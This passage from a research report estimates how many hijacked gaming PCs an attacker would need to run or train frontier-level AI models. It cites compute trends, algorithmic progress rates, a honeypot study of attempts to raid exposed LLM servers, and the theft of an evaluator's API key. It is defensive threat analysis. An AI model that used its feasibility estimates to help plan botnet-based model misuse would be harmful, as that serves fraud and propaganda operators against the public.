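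The key worked only for models the public could already use. In May 2026, other attackers made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. METR had received a warning that the attackers wanted money and might be looking for access to frontier models. It found no sign that they had reached anything private. An evaluator can be a tempting target because labs give it access to unreleased models, some with the safeguards switched off.

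Attackers also look for private servers that run open-weight models. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a researcher disguised a tiny Raspberry Pi computer as a powerful AI server, using 500 saved answers. Requests testing its capabilities began about four hours after it went online. It received more than 113,000 requests over the next month, and 23% of them were attempts to find AI models or agents to exploit. In the last week alone, there were 175 active attempts to use the supposed model.

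The intruders seemed to want free computing rather than anything secret. One asked for an erotic novel, another tried to extract information from a microprocessor's technical documents, and another tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server. A single decoy can't show how many real servers are exposed, and Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks. But attackers do want these machines. Botnet operators have already taken over thousands of servers that run AI software, mostly to mine cryptocurrency.

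Neither kind of theft gives the attacker a closed model's weights. They stay on the lab's servers, where the lab can filter requests, keep records and cancel the key, and the attacker can't alter the model. After METR replaced its stolen key, the thief had only the answers already received. No lab supervises a hijacked private server, but the model on it is usually one the attacker could have downloaded.

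Known criminals have rarely used the best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved its strongest model families, Fable and Mythos. Access controls may be working, criminals may not need the best models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

### What a modest botnet is good for

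A botnet of gaming PCs is far better at running many copies of a small model than at training a large one. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Each PC downloads the model once, which takes about 13 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and then answers questions on its own, so no computing power is lost to splitting the work across machines.

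Suppose an attacker has 1,000 such PCs, each free for 7.2 hours a day and able to generate 30 tokens a second. Together they would produce about 780 million tokens a day, or 580 million words, which is enough for fraud or propaganda on a very large scale. But the same PCs would supply less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power needed for frontier training, even before the distribution loss.

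Small models have become good enough for some of this work. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. Both findings rest on test scores, which may overstate the abilities of small models for the same reasons that they overstate those of open models.

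Puri also used real cases to estimate the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, fraudulent e-mail, voice cloning and faked images. Ten V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017, would provide more than his upper estimate for each campaign he studied, and ten used ones cost a few thousand dollars. He assumed the campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he accepts that nobody has fully proved such models can carry out all of them.

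So even for running small models, a botnet saves its operator less money than one might expect. Judged by peak speed and hours of use, 1,000 gaming PCs match about 15 H100s, which would cost about $1,100 a day to rent. Hijacked PCs also have the advantage that no hosting company can close the account, but an attacker who owns a few old chips has the same advantage without breaking into a thousand homes. The television boxes in the largest recent botnets are too weak to run even small models.

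### When no released model will do

An attacker has the most reason to hijack millions of machines if they want a capability that no open model has. They could instead wait for an open model to catch up, which may take no longer than the training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December, and the run in the base count takes 100 days, so someone might release an equally good model for free at about the time the attacker's run finished.

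A capability that one AI lab restricts can become publicly available within months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also had strong abilities of this kind. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165.

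Waiting for open models to catch up might not always work. A few companies produce nearly all the leading open models, and they could stop publishing weights or fall further behind. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. A lab might also keep a capability entirely to itself, and an attacker who wanted the exact model behind it would have to steal the weights.

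If the missing capability is narrow, such as skill in an obscure technical field, the natural approach is to fine-tune an open model. The attacker then lacks good examples and a way to check the answers, and a botnet provides neither. If no lab has the capability, matching a lab's computing power would not be enough, because the attacker would also need better methods than the labs have.

That leaves someone who already knows how to train a frontier model, has the data, and can't wait a few months. A government or large company in that position could buy or rent chips. A lone hijacker would gain most in cybersecurity, if open models in that field really are six to seven months behind. If they finished training in 100 days, they would have the capability about three months before everyone else. But they would have to control 13 million gaming PCs from the first day, or about 130 million to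 make up for the distribution loss.

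## How the required number of machines changes over time

If long-run trends continue, the number of hijacked gaming PCs needed to match the largest training run will nearly quadruple each year. Reaching a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's, takes fewer PCs each year because training methods and graphics cards both improve.

### Matching the newest models

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Graphics cards improve much more slowly. Epoch AI studied 1,948 general-purpose graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, which means it grew 1.35 times a year.

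The required number of machines therefore grows about 3.7-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.35), or nearly 14-fold in two years. The table starts from Grok 4, released in July 2025, and holds the run length at 100 days.

| Years after Grok 4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Speed of a gaming card (FLOP/s) | Gaming PCs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹³ | 13 million |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 48 million |
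| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹³ | 180 million |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 650 million |

An attacker could slow this growth by training for longer, as the labs have done. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If the attacker's runs also lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, the required number of machines would grow by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 3.7. But the attacker would have to hold the botnet for longer with each new run, and lengthening runs would stop helping once they reached about nine months.

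Compute for the largest known training run has recently grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold a year. GPT-6 Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 and used an estimated 1.9 times as much compute, while the trend would have meant 6.5 times. This is growth by a factor of 1.7 a year, at which the number of gaming PCs needed to match the largest run would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. However, two estimates are too few to establish a slowdown. The estimate for Astra could be too low by a factor of three, in which case compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year.

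Chip supply is another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only 2.5-fold a year. Labs can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading labs may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. If training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of gaming PCs needed would still almost double annually.

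Home hardware may also fall behind its old trend. The RTX 5070 of 2025 is only 52% faster with 16-bit numbers than the RTX 3070 of 2020, a gain of about 10% a year. Counting the newer card's 8-bit speed raises that to about 29% a year, but an attacker can switch to 8-bit arithmetic only once. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a leaker's claim that Nvidia is putting data-centre chips first. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* extends the rumour to AMD. Even if both companies released nothing new, the average hijacked PC would improve for a while as owners replaced old cards. After that, the required number of machines would grow as fast as frontier compute.

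### Matching GPT-4

The earlier calculation for stolen methods was based on the compute needed for a given ability falling threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes gains from better training data and improvements in the later stages of training, as well as from better algorithms.

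GPT-4 shows what these rates would mean for a hijacker:

1. OpenAI trained it with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 100 days, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP every second.
2. A hijacked gaming PC averages 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so repeating the same computation today would take about 540,000 of them.
3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 3.75 years before December 2026. If methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed to match it has fallen by a factor of 3^3.75, or about 61.
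4. Dividing 540,000 by 61 gives about 8,800 gaming PCs.

| Yearly saving from better methods | Compute to match GPT-4 in December 2026 (FLOP) | Gaming PCs for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 540,000 |
| 2 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 40,000 |
| 3 times | 3.4 × 10²³ | 8,800 |
| 10 times | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 96 |
| 50 times | 9 × 10¹⁸ | less than 1 |

These counts leave out the distribution loss, which would raise the first one to about 2.5 million.

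The last row is not believable, because it would mean that one gaming PC, available for 7.2 hours a day, could train a model as good as GPT-4 in just over three weeks. The tenfold row also looks too low for an attacker, since it implies less than a sixth of the compute used to train the much smaller Pluralis-8B.

Covenant-72B's results suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls far more slowly outside the leading labs. Nearly three years after Llama 2 70B, it scored slightly higher on a broad exam with a little over half the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year. This estimate comes from one comparison on one exam. It also includes the efficiency lost by training across scattered machines, but a hijacker would have that loss too.

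### Why estimates of progress disagree

Developers rarely publish how much compute a model took, so researchers have few models to compare. The error ranges of the progress estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Comparing a single pair of models can also give an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation would turn this into progress of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

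The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, has one of the highest estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* picks out the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The method seems to suit this question, because an attacker would also be catching up with a known ability. But a commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

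Much of the measured progress may also be unavailable to someone with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many gains come from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. In its experiments, replacing an older kind of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, extrapolating the paper's results to 10²³ FLOP implies overall progress of about 2.2 times a year. That is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the extrapolation is weak evidence for the exact rate.

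Better data probably explains much of the rest, and some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the original's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. An attacker could reduce compute this way only by copying from an existing model, which is a different project from training one independently.

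For a lone attacker training a model at GPT-4's level, the safest assumption is therefore that the number of machines needed falls by a factor of two to three each year, to between 9,000 and 40,000 gaming PCs. If one hijacked PC in ten had a suitable card, the botnet would need 90,000 to 400,000 machines, which is well within the size of real botnets. Doing the same work in 100 days with rented H100s would take about 130 to 610 of them and cost $1 million to $4.4 million. The attacker would have little reason to do either, because models better than GPT-4 are free to download.

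*The Closing Window* (2026) considers the possibility that this trend continues until a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls on large collections of chips would then be useless, and an attacker wouldn't need a botnet.

### Training costs and the price of answers

AI is also getting cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price a customer pays to reach a given score on a test falls by a factor of about 13 each year. For example, scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

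This rate is for the price of running finished models, so it doesn't belong in the formula for training. Using it in the GPT-4 example would give 36 gaming PCs instead of 8,800. The two rates can differ because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company can even lower the price by using more training compute, since a small model trained on more text may match a larger one and cost less to run.

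*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices were falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then compared only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result beside two similar figures, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similarity supports a threefold saving in training less strongly than it appears to, because the result from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

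### Whether willing participants will catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. They were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the gap would shrink about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years, in mid-2031, if both trends held.

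It doubts they will, mainly because the networks would run out of hardware. Frontier companies can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to train over the internet, so decentralised training will probably remain the work of smaller groups. Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how much hardware such groups could gather.

At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. This assumes the project's record speed is accurate, but the true figure was probably about half as much.

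Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will provide when a network pays them. Its machines make 943 exahashes (943 × 10¹⁸ guesses at a winning number) per second. A mining company put the cost of one exahash per second at $30 million, with about $19 million for the machines and $11 million for power and buildings. At that price, the whole network would cost about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

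If a decentralised network starts at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, and grows 20-fold a year while frontier runs grow fivefold, it reaches the Bitcoin limit in just under three years. Frontier runs are then still about 16 times larger. With Folding@home as the limit, the network stops growing after about 14 months, when frontier runs are still about 165 times larger.

Early evidence suggests that training runs in 2026 are below the trend. To stay on the trend, a network would have to complete a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, 25 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

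### Why a hijacker has a lower limit

A hijacker can take only machines that people have already bought for other purposes, while someone who pays for computing power can get people to buy suitable machines, put them where electricity is cheap and run them all day. Hijacking Bitcoin's $30 billion of mining hardware wouldn't help, because its chips are built for a single calculation and can't train a model.

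The supply of hijacked machines has also hardly grown. The Mariposa botnet had 12.7 million internet addresses in 2009, and the BadBox 2.0 botnet had just over 10 million devices in 2025. Those counts aren't strictly comparable, but they show nothing like 20-fold yearly growth. Frontier training compute, by contrast, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### What would overturn the estimate

Far more powerful home computers would reduce the required number most directly. If every gaming PC had a card as fast as an H100, the base count would fall from 13 million to about 650,000. At the historical rate, a mid-range card will take about nine years to reach that speed. Memory is growing more slowly than speed. It doubles about every three years in Epoch AI's data on general-purpose cards, so it would take more than eight years to grow from 12 gigabytes to the H100's 80. The change could be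 sudden if manufacturers start selling home PCs designed to run large AI models.

A training method that required machines to exchange very little data could remove the loss from distributing the work and make slow connections usable. That would cut the number of machines needed from about 130 million to 13 million, but no further, because they would still have to do the same computation.

The trend would reverse if labs stopped increasing their training compute. Better cards alone would then reduce the number of machines needed by about a quarter each year, and better methods would reduce it further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI could speed up progress in methods by automating the research. Labs would probably benefit first, since they have the best models and the chips for experiments, but an attacker could use the methods once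 they became public.

The figures below are worth checking every year. The first three affect the base count directly.

| Figure | Latest value | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest known run | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, September 2026 | doubling it doubles the count |
| 16-bit speed of the most common gaming card | 6.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | doubling the typical speed halves the count |
| Availability of hijacked PCs | 30%, assumed | a measurement would replace the weakest input |
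| Memory of the most common gaming card | 12 gigabytes | more memory means fewer machines per replica |
| Typical home upload speed | 60 megabits per second | faster uploads let more PCs take part |
| Largest decentralised run | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, March 2026 | growth above fivefold a year narrows the gap with frontier runs |
| Yearly saving from better methods | 10 times, with a range of 2 to 50 | a higher rate lowers the count for a fixed ability |
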